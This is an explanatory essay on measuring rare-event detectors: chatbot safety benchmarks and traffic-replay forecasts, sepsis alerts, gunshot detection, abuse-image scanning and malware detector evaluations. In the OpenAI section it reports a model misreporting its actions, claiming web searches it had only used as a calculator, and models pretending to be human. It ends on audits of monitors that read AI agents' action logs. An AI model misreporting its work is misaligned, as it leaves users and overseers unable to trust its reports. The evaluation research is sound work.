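In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI described safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that emerge gradually. It checked for side effects and found that responses in everyday chats stayed broadly comparable. This is reassuring for most users, but an average over everyday chats would hardly change if the system wrongly treated one in 1,000 of them as dangerous.

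### Tests made of difficult cases

Because the conversations are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on cases it picks as likely to produce bad responses. Its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, have long included similar tests for forbidden content. By the time of GPT-5, models were close to perfect on the standard set, so OpenAI added a harder one called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.4 card that it built this set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. This is less clear from the set's name, which suggests a sample of ordinary use, and from the GPT-5 card, which describes the conversations as representative of production data.

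The argument for difficult tests is efficiency, as it was for the chatbot company's written examples. If a model fails on 10% of a test set, a developer gets 100 failures from 1,000 conversations, and can study them, fix them and measure the improvement. The developer can also include dangers so rare that they might never appear in a sample of traffic.

OpenAI's mental-health results show what curated tests can get wrong. The company reports how often two versions of GPT-5 responded as intended on its hard tests, and separately estimates how much undesired responses fell in live traffic.

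| Topic | Undesired responses on the hard test, before and after | Reduction on the hard test | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The hard tests correctly predicted the direction of the change for all three topics. They were close on its size for self-harm but overstated the improvement for the other two. For psychosis and mania, undesired responses fell to about a ninth of their earlier level on the test and to about a third in live traffic.

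A test set built from one model's failures is also biased against that model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1% of prompts, but on different ones. If a developer collects the old model's failures and runs both models on them, the new model will pass almost all of them and look far better, even though users would see just as many failures as before.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, tested at OpenAI, for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers took random conversations with an earlier model, deleted everything after a particular user message, and had the new model write the next response. A language model then graded each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. The study covered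 about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases.

They compared these forecasts with Challenging Prompts, a test built from real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When the live rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the Challenging Prompts 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This comparison covered only forbidden content, apparently nine categories over three releases, so it included at most 27 cases. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the replayed conversations were right 84% of the time.

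Forecasts of the actual rates were less accurate, generally within a factor of two to five. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on a behavior the team calls calculator hacking. An earlier model had used its browser as a calculator and told users it had searched the web, as The Decoder explains in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

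Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Without these differences between replay and product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Last month's traffic may therefore be a good guide to next month's, at least for behaviour that is already fairly common among ordinary users.

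For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall as the replayed conversations. The replayed conversations gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They are most useful when a rate has changed, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

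The study has two limits that matter for rare events. First, it excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models through other software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Misuse may be more common in some of that traffic. Second, the same grader produced both the forecasts and the live rates. If it missed half of the real cases, both figures would be half what they should be, and they would still agree.

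An imperfect grader can also create a false trend. In a test on production-like traffic, OpenAI saw more cases of GPT-5.5 pretending to be human and giving overconfident answers. OpenAI suggested that the grader might be making more false positives on the new model's responses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5: The System Card*, replies that a developer should assume the worst until it has investigated the flaws in its test. This seems right for a safety decision, and reading a few hundred of the flagged responses from each model would probably show whether the increase was real.

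OpenAI now uses both approaches. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on Challenging Prompts and another on forecasts from replayed traffic, which came from OpenAI's own staff using its coding tool. In its overview of Astra's safety, OpenAI claims that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The claim is about challenging requests from live use and from paid attackers, so it doesn't show how often Astra refuses ordinary users.

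All of these live measurements come from the companies that run the systems. Outsiders can replay WildChat conversations instead, which Williams and colleagues found gave weaker but still useful forecasts. In November 2026, OpenAI began giving four outside organisations access to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If those assessors can read samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, they could check what share of flags are correct and how many harmful conversations go unflagged, neither of which a flag rate measures.

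## Audits of detectors in hospitals, cities and messaging services

Hospitals and police forces have acted on alerts from rare-event detectors for years, and independent auditors have evaluated some of these detectors. The audits often find much worse results than the developers claimed. Unrepresentative training data explain only part of the gap. Auditors and developers also disagree about what counts as a positive, some alerts arrive after a doctor has already noticed the problem, and staff ignore or silence many others.

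### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and quick treatment saves lives. Epic Systems' medical records software, used by more than half of American hospitals, includes a sepsis detector called the Epic Sepsis Model. It repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic's information sheet for the model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test on their own hospital's records and found an AUROC of 0.63. The test covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

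Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model missed 1,709 of these cases even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. Its true-positive rate was therefore 33%, and its precision was 12%. Random alerts would have had a precision of about 7%, so an alert from the model less than doubled the estimated chance of sepsis.

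Doctors had already noticed many of the patients that the model flagged. Only 183 of the septic patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, or one such patient for about every 38 alerts. Doctors promptly treated 60% of the septic patients that the model missed, but not the remaining 680 or so.

The original paper reported that staff would have to evaluate 15 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and news reports repeated the figure. The journal's correction, *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021), changed it to eight, which follows from a precision of 12%. If staff instead re-evaluated patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case.

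### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In the same statement, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic described the 183 patients as people "who otherwise might have been missed". Epic later added that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies of the product, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

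The objection about the threshold is weak. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and although it missed two-thirds of the cases, a higher one would have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold. The objection about definitions is much stronger.

### Why the first model did worse than claimed

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to those American health agencies use, and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company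 had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Adding patients from more hospitals would not have fixed this if their sepsis was labelled the same way.

The first model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study, in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. The model therefore did no better than chance at separating high-risk from low-risk patients when a warning would have been most useful.

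The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the sepsis model "identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases", falling to 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to be AUROCs, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 could still miss most cases at its chosen threshold.

Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. More representative training data might reduce this kind of error. The results were even worse at two county emergency departments in Texas. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a true-positive rate of 14.7%, a precision of 7.6% and a median warning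 time of zero minutes.

Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 reached the United States, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. This was clearly a distribution shift, but the number of alerts doesn't show how many were wrong. COVID-19 can cause organ failure, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

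A detector can also fail because of how people use it. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the same commentary. A correct alert counts as a success in a validation study even if nobody reads it and the patient gets no benefit.

### The second model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It can train on each hospital's own records, and it uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of both infection and organ failure. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition didn't exist when the company developed its first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

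Three evaluations in 2026 tested the new version on Sepsis-3 cases. The table compares them at thresholds that catch about 60% of the cases.

| Evaluation | Hospital encounters | Trained on local records | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

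The first row comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Epic had told the researchers that its own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the company's claim was fairly accurate. The new model also did better than the old one at all four health systems, where the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

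Precision is still low because sepsis is rare. Even at the health system with the highest precision, three in four flagged patients didn't develop sepsis. Local tests are also still necessary, because the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, although both had trained the model on their own patients.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so Wong and colleagues left patients who became septic during that time out of the 60% figure. These patients made up 30% of the septic patients at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model gave a usable warning for only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

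In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new model in shadow deployment at Mass General Brigham and compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis. They chose a separate threshold for each definition to balance the two error rates.

| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
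| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row uses the same patients and scores, so the differences come entirely from the definitions and the thresholds chosen for them. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its precision was lower than under Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. A hospital that bought the detector to improve its quality reports could be disappointed to get lower precision than a researcher had correctly measured under Sepsis-3.

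Dutta and colleagues also repeated the timing test that the first model had failed. Counting only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactic acid test, another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

### One score per patient or one every 15 minutes

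The new model produces a score every 15 minutes, and most evaluations reduce these to one score per patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that this makes the detector look too good. To get one score per patient, they took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and from the whole stay for everyone else. This method uses information that no doctor has at the time, and it discards any earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis.

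Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated each hour's scores by whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the precision from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues had found a smaller drop in AUROC, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours. One possible reason for the difference is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. Most sepsis began soon after arrival, when the scores were also highest, so comparing new arrivals with long-stay patients raises the AUROC.

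Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, with the same model and patients, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that some correct alerts were muted because they came soon after false alarms. The drop may overstate the harm, because a doctor would already have been watching some of these patients after the first alert.

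In 2026, Epic responded to a critical review of sepsis detectors by citing the validation at four health systems, according to TechTarget. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations used the new model, but more than 100 still used the original.

### Gunshot detection in New York and Chicago

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones across a city to detect and locate gunfire. Company staff review each sound before alerting the police. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a company spokesperson claimed "a 97 percent accuracy rate" across all its police customers over four years and said that the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics had verified the figure.

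The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that between 8% and 20% of ShotSpotter's gunshot alerts were confirmed as shootings, depending on the month. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. Based on the average times the auditors calculated, officers spent about 430 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm.

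Chicago's Office of Inspector General had reported a similar result in 2021. Of 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, about 9% led police to evidence of a gun crime. Police had recorded no outcome for roughly one alert in six, and among the rest the share was 11%. Chicago stopped using the system in 2024.

SoundThinking replied that the New York audit used the wrong metrics, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*. New York's police also defended the system. The comptroller recommended that the city not renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation. The comptroller's office later returned a renewal contract without registering it, for procedural reasons and not because of the audit, according to its statement *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*.

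### Is an alert without evidence a false alarm?

The New York audit separates unfounded alerts, which police decided were wrong, from unconfirmed alerts, for which they found no proof either way. An unconfirmed alert may be a real gunshot that left no evidence, because someone fired into the air and left, picked up the cartridge cases, or used a revolver, which doesn't eject them. It may also be a car backfiring, which leaves no evidence either. These categories don't support the CBS News report that the audit showed "false alarms 87% of the time".

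The June figures are therefore consistent with a precision anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was a false alarm, to 95%, if every one was real gunfire. The upper figure is close to the company's 97%. The company and the comptroller could both be counting correctly if the company treats an alert as accurate unless someone shows it was wrong, while the comptroller counts only confirmed alerts.

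Which of these figures to use depends partly on what the city is paying for. A police department that wants to find victims, suspects and evidence gets them from about 13% of alerts, whatever caused the others. Neither figure shows whether the microphones mistake fireworks for guns. Controlled test shots would help measure how often the system detects gunfire, and recordings of fireworks and backfires from the same streets would help measure false alarms, although both would be curated tests.

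The audit identified a problem with SoundThinking's contract, which set a target for avoiding missed shootings but none for false alarms. The company met its 90% target in almost every borough. Because it faces no penalty for false alarms, it has a reason to send doubtful alerts. The audit didn't establish that SoundThinking had trained its detector on unrepresentative sounds, and training it on better data wouldn't remove that incentive.

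### Scanning messages for child abuse images

Messaging services use two methods to find images of child sexual abuse. One compares each image with fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. The fingerprints still match after small changes such as resizing. The other uses a classifier to detect abuse in images nobody has identified before. It has to distinguish abuse from a family's beach photographs and estimate whether a person is 17 or 19. The file-path detector described earlier also looks for unidentified material, but without examining the images.

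When the European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that could require scanning, it cited developers' figures for both methods. According to those figures, one widely used matching tool makes at most one false match in 50 billion images, and a classifier from the American organisation Thorn could reach a precision of 99.9%.

These claims differ in how well they predict errors on live traffic. Suppose people send a billion images a day through a service and 1,000 of them show abuse. At one false match in 50 billion, the matching tool would raise a false alarm about once every 50 days. The classifier's 99.9% precision depends on how common abuse images were in the test. If they made up half of the test set and the classifier caught 80% of them, its false-positive rate was 0.08%. On the live service, it would then catch 800 abuse images a day and wrongly flag about 800,000 others, for a precision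 of 0.1%. To keep its 99.9% precision, it would need a false-positive rate below one in a billion.

National police figures are a partial check on these claims. In 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from the American clearing house that collects them from online companies. The office judged 106,353 of them (52%) potentially criminal under German law, up from 50% in 2023.

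This does not mean that the false-alarm rate is 48%. Some reports concern material that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany, some contain too little information to assess, and some come from users or moderators instead of detectors. Company staff may also have removed false alarms before reporting, in which case the detector's own precision could be lower than 52%. The same difficulties apply to the British referral figures that Levy and Robinson cite.

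The European Commission had this problem in 2023, when it reviewed the temporary law that lets services scan messages voluntarily. Companies reported their errors in different ways, and member states supplied incomplete figures on what happened to reports of flagged content. To separate a detector's errors from differences in law, police would need to record why they closed each case and which method flagged the image.

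### Verification bias

An audit that follows up alerts can estimate precision because somebody investigates the items the detector flags, but hardly anyone investigates the rest. Verification bias is the error that arises when the detector's decision affects whether anyone learns the truth about an item.

Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of *t*, and people confirm every positive that it flags. Of the positives that it misses, they discover only a share *v* in some other way. An auditor who divides the flagged positives by all the known positives gets:

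measured true-positive rate = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*v*)

The detector's measured detection rate rises when people find fewer of the cases it missed. If it catches 60% of positives and people find half of the rest, the measured rate is 75%. If they find only a tenth of the rest, the measured rate is 94%.

Microphones could meet New York's 90% target while missing more than 10% of shootings, because police can count a missed shooting only if they learn of it from a witness, a victim or physical evidence. If police learn of only a quarter of the shootings that the microphones miss, a measured detection rate of 90% corresponds to a true rate of 69%. The shootings they never learn of probably include many that injured nobody, so the true rate for shootings with victims may be closer to the measured rate.

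Misses are much easier to count in the sepsis studies because hospitals keep records on patients who triggered no alert. The Michigan researchers counted 1,709 misses this way. But the labels in later studies still depend partly on what doctors did. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone with sepsis who never received treatment. If the detector fails to flag such a patient, the study doesn't record a miss, so the measured true-positive rate can be too high. If the detector does flag the patient, the study records a false alarm, so the measured precision can be too low.

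Live alerts can create a second bias. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. The detector then appears to have predicted a case that its own alert helped to label. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new model went live, which suggests the effect was small. But the old model had already been sending alerts, so the historical levels may include the same bias. The evaluations at Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoid this bias because doctors there never saw the scores.

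Private messages have no equivalent of the hospital record. Nobody reviews a random sample of the images that a service didn't flag, so its reports to the police can't show how many abuse images it missed. The matching method misses every image that isn't a close copy of one on its list, so a service that used only this method could have almost perfect precision while missing all newly made material.

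## Surveys of how detectors are evaluated

Each audit of a hospital, police or messaging system examined one product, so it can't show whether a failure like the first Epic Sepsis Model's was unusual or typical. Some researchers instead collect many published evaluations and count how many share a weakness. With enough evaluations of the same detector, they can also check whether those with the weakness report higher scores.

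### The diagnostic odds ratio

To compare many medical tests, researchers usually combine the two error rates into one number, the diagnostic odds ratio. It is the odds of a positive result for a sick person divided by the odds for a healthy one. For a true-positive rate *t* and a false-positive rate *f*:

diagnostic odds ratio = [*t* / (1 − *t*)] / [*f* / (1 − *f*)]

Suppose a test flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. The odds of being flagged are 4 to 1 for the sick and 1 to 9 for the healthy, so the odds ratio is 4 × 9 = 36. A test that flags both groups at the same rate has an odds ratio of 1.

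To measure the effect of a study design, researchers divide the ratio found with that design by the ratio found without it. The result is the relative diagnostic odds ratio. If it is 3, studies with the design would report 108 for this test instead of 36. That could happen in several ways:

| How the ratio rises from 36 to 108 | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per true alarm at 1% prevalence |
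|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, for comparison | 80% | 10% | 12.4 |
| Only the true-positive rate improves | 92% | 10% | 10.7 |
| Both improve equally (in odds) | 87% | 6.0% | 6.8 |
| Only the false-positive rate improves | 80% | 3.6% | 4.4 |

For a rare event, the last row would mislead a developer about false alarms far more than the second row would. The diagnostic odds ratio can't distinguish the two rows. It can also stay the same when the rates change, since a test with rates of 90% and 20% also has a ratio of 36, despite raising twice as many false alarms.

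### Sick patients and separate controls

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 218 test evaluations from 184 studies. Some evaluations compared sick people with a separate control group, much as the chatbot company did with its harmful and harmless examples. These evaluations produced diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those from evaluations on ordinary clinical patients. The 95% confidence interval was 2.0 to 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

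Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, did a similar analysis of 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which the earlier survey had used. They separately analyzed a more extreme design, which compares severe cases with healthy people. This design raised the ratio by a factor of 4.9, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, which is compatible with very large inflation, no inflation, or a modest reduction.

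The interval is wide because only five of the 487 studies used this design, and they covered only two tests. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for one class of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Rutjes and colleagues also used a statistical model that allows a design's effect to vary between tests, whereas Lijmer and colleagues had assumed the same effect for all. If the effect varies, the earlier interval of 2.0 to 4.5 is probably too narrow. Together, the two surveys provide good evidence that separate control groups usually make a test look better, but they give only a rough estimate of how much.

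They also measured the effects of other designs:

| Design | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people and a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37), severe cases and healthy people only |
| A different method of confirming the disease for some patients | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | About 1.6, not statistically significant |
| Data collected retrospectively | No clear effect (about 1.0) | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) |
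| Patients not enrolled consecutively | No effect on average | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | Not reported | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) |

*Relative diagnostic odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

The second row has an equivalent at the chatbot company. If experts read the flagged conversations and a cheaper language model labels the rest, the company is judging the two groups by different standards, and the language model may miss the same cases as the detector.

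In the last row, selection made the tests look worse. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that doctors may not refer patients who are obviously ill or obviously well. The patients they do refer would then be the difficult ones, as in a curated set full of hard negatives.

*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case–control designs affect measured accuracy. The sources of bias it examined generally affected the true-positive rate more than the false-positive rate. If this is also true of AI detectors, an unrepresentative test may distort the measured rate of misses more than the rate of false alarms.

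### Why the average can't correct one test

Dividing an inflated diagnostic odds ratio by three does not always correct it. The chatbot company's curated test had a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, which give a ratio of 931, or 310 after dividing by three. In the hypothetical live traffic with harder cases, the rates were 60% and 5%, which give a ratio of only 28.5. The curated test had therefore inflated the ratio by a factor of about 33.

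Adjusting for the average bias can also overcorrect. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a genetic test, then removed four that had recruited control patients not suspected of having the disease, and concluded that this made no material difference. However, the five remaining studies gave a diagnostic odds ratio of 280 with a confidence interval from 69 to 1,130, so a threefold bias could easily have gone undetected.

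The surveys are also observational. Researchers who recruit separate control groups may differ in other ways from those who test ordinary patients, for example by studying newer tests. Rutjes and colleagues adjusted for the design features that studies reported, but many studies reported them poorly. These surveys can show that a design tends to go with higher scores, but learning how a particular detector performs still requires testing it on representative data.

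### Thirty security papers

In computer security, few detectors have been through enough separate evaluations to calculate how much their reported performance is inflated on average. Surveys mostly count weaknesses in the evaluations, and researchers then rerun a few experiments to see how much a weakness can change the results.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Sampling bias, meaning data that don't adequately represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. In 73%, the developers had used information that they wouldn't have in practice, such as data from the future. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers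 discussed only 22% of the instances of pitfalls found.

These percentages don't measure how wrong the results were. Arp and colleagues accept that some sampling bias is almost inevitable, so the 90% can include papers with slightly unusual data sets as well as papers with useless ones. The team chose the 30 papers as representative examples of prominent machine-learning work, not at random. But the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt when the text was unclear.

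The team also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their opinion. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the 30 papers. All accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, but on average they agreed with only 63% of the findings. People who disliked the project may have been less likely to reply.

### An app store as a shortcut

A case study by Arp and colleagues shows how sampling bias can arise from reasonable choices. AndroZoo is a public collection of Android apps from Google Play, Chinese app stores and other sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese stores. A researcher who samples harmless and malicious apps without checking their origin will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese stores.

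The team trained two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play.

| | DREBIN, malware from Chinese stores | DREBIN, malware from Google Play | OPSEQS, malware from Chinese stores | OPSEQS, malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
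| True-positive rate | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |

DREBIN's miss rate more than quadrupled, from 3.6% to 15.4%, but its accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point because ten in eleven apps were harmless. Its false-positive rate, calculated from the other figures, roughly doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was Google Play's web address, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Malware on Google Play may also be harder to detect because it has passed Google's own checks, which could explain some of the drop in performance.

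In another case study, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a network intrusion detector built from neural networks, with a rule that only counts packets of data in ten-second windows. They used a simulated infection of household devices on which researchers had already evaluated Kitsune. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the rule caught 99.6%. The simulated attack was unrealistically conspicuous, so the test couldn't show whether Kitsune was any good at finding subtle attacks.

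Arp and colleagues took these examples from areas where they had published. The examples show that a pitfall can greatly change a result, but not how much it changes results on average.

A newer survey, *Chasing Shadows*, covers language models. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 papers they judged relevant from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances. The earlier survey's figure was 22%, but it used a different list of pitfalls, so researchers have not necessarily become less open.

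One of the nine pitfalls is cutting off long inputs. In the data that Evertz and colleagues examined, 49% of the vulnerable pieces of code were longer than 512 tokens, a common input limit. A detector with that limit may miss a flaw because it is in the part that was cut off. Another pitfall is test data leaking into the training set. When the team deliberately added 20% of the test data to the training set, F1 scores rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

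### Malware from the future

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-tested published malware detectors to measure two weaknesses in evaluation that they considered widespread. The first is that developers often mix apps from several years and split them at random, so the detector trains on some apps that are newer than the ones in its test. New malware often comes in families so closely related that one example in the training data can be enough to recognise the rest. In real use, a detector also faces families that didn't exist when it was trained.

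The second weakness is that some tests contain an unrealistic share of malware. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on about 10%. In one published evaluation, 86% of the test apps were malware.

They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and tested DREBIN and another detector, MaMaDroid. In the realistic test, the detectors trained on apps from 2014 and had to classify those from the next two years. These are the F1 scores:

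| Dates | Malware in training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Mixed | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test apps newer than training apps | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Test apps newer than training apps | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When 90% of the apps are malware, the detector's decline over time is hard to see. A detector that flagged every app would have a precision of 90%, a true-positive rate of 100% and an F1 score of 0.95, which is about the same as the scores of 0.94 and 0.96. With 10% malware, flagging every app would score only 0.18, and the decline becomes visible.

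The two weaknesses also changed which detector looked best. A developer going by the highest scores in the original papers would have chosen MaMaDroid, but it came last in the realistic test, behind DREBIN and a neural network that scored 0.64.

Even this test was easier than real use in one respect, because Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three virus scanners had flagged. These apps made up about 13% of the collection, and their labels were uncertain. Arp and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later advised against removing uncertain cases from test data. They also note that people install malware less often than most experiments assume, so a test with 10% malware may still contain too much to represent what a detector would see on phones.

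An extended version of *TESSERACT* by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 Android apps over five years and again found that performance could fall by up to 50%. It also covered malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where performance fell less over time. Other kinds of detector therefore won't necessarily decay as quickly as Android ones.

### Audits of AI detectors

Before their experiments on hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of an agent's actions.

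| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What share of a mixed test set were attacks or anomalies? | 16.5% to 86.3% |
| Did the evaluation vary that share? | None of 11 |
| Did it test on a second source of data? | Six did not, and five did so only in part |
| Did it report a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold? | Four of 11 |
| Did it test any kind of distribution shift? | Eight did, in a limited form |

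The range in the first row comes from eight evaluations because the other three had no suitable mixed test set. "In part" covers tests such as running a detector on a new source that contains only attacks, which can reveal misses but not false alarms.

Abbasi and colleagues ran targeted searches up to September 2026 without a registered protocol, so their audit wasn't a systematic review, and they say they may have missed relevant detectors. Six of the eleven evaluations in the audit had no test on a second source. Even if the eleven were a random sample, that result would be compatible with anywhere from 23% to 83% of the field lacking such a test.

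Published precisions are hard to compare because precision depends on prevalence and test sets contain different shares of attacks, but a reader can often correct for this. Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a precision of 95% on a test set that is 45% attacks. Its false-positive rate must then be 3.9%, and with the same error rates its precision would be 32% at a 2% attack rate. No similar correction is possible when a detector was tested on data from only one source, because its error rates may not hold on new data.

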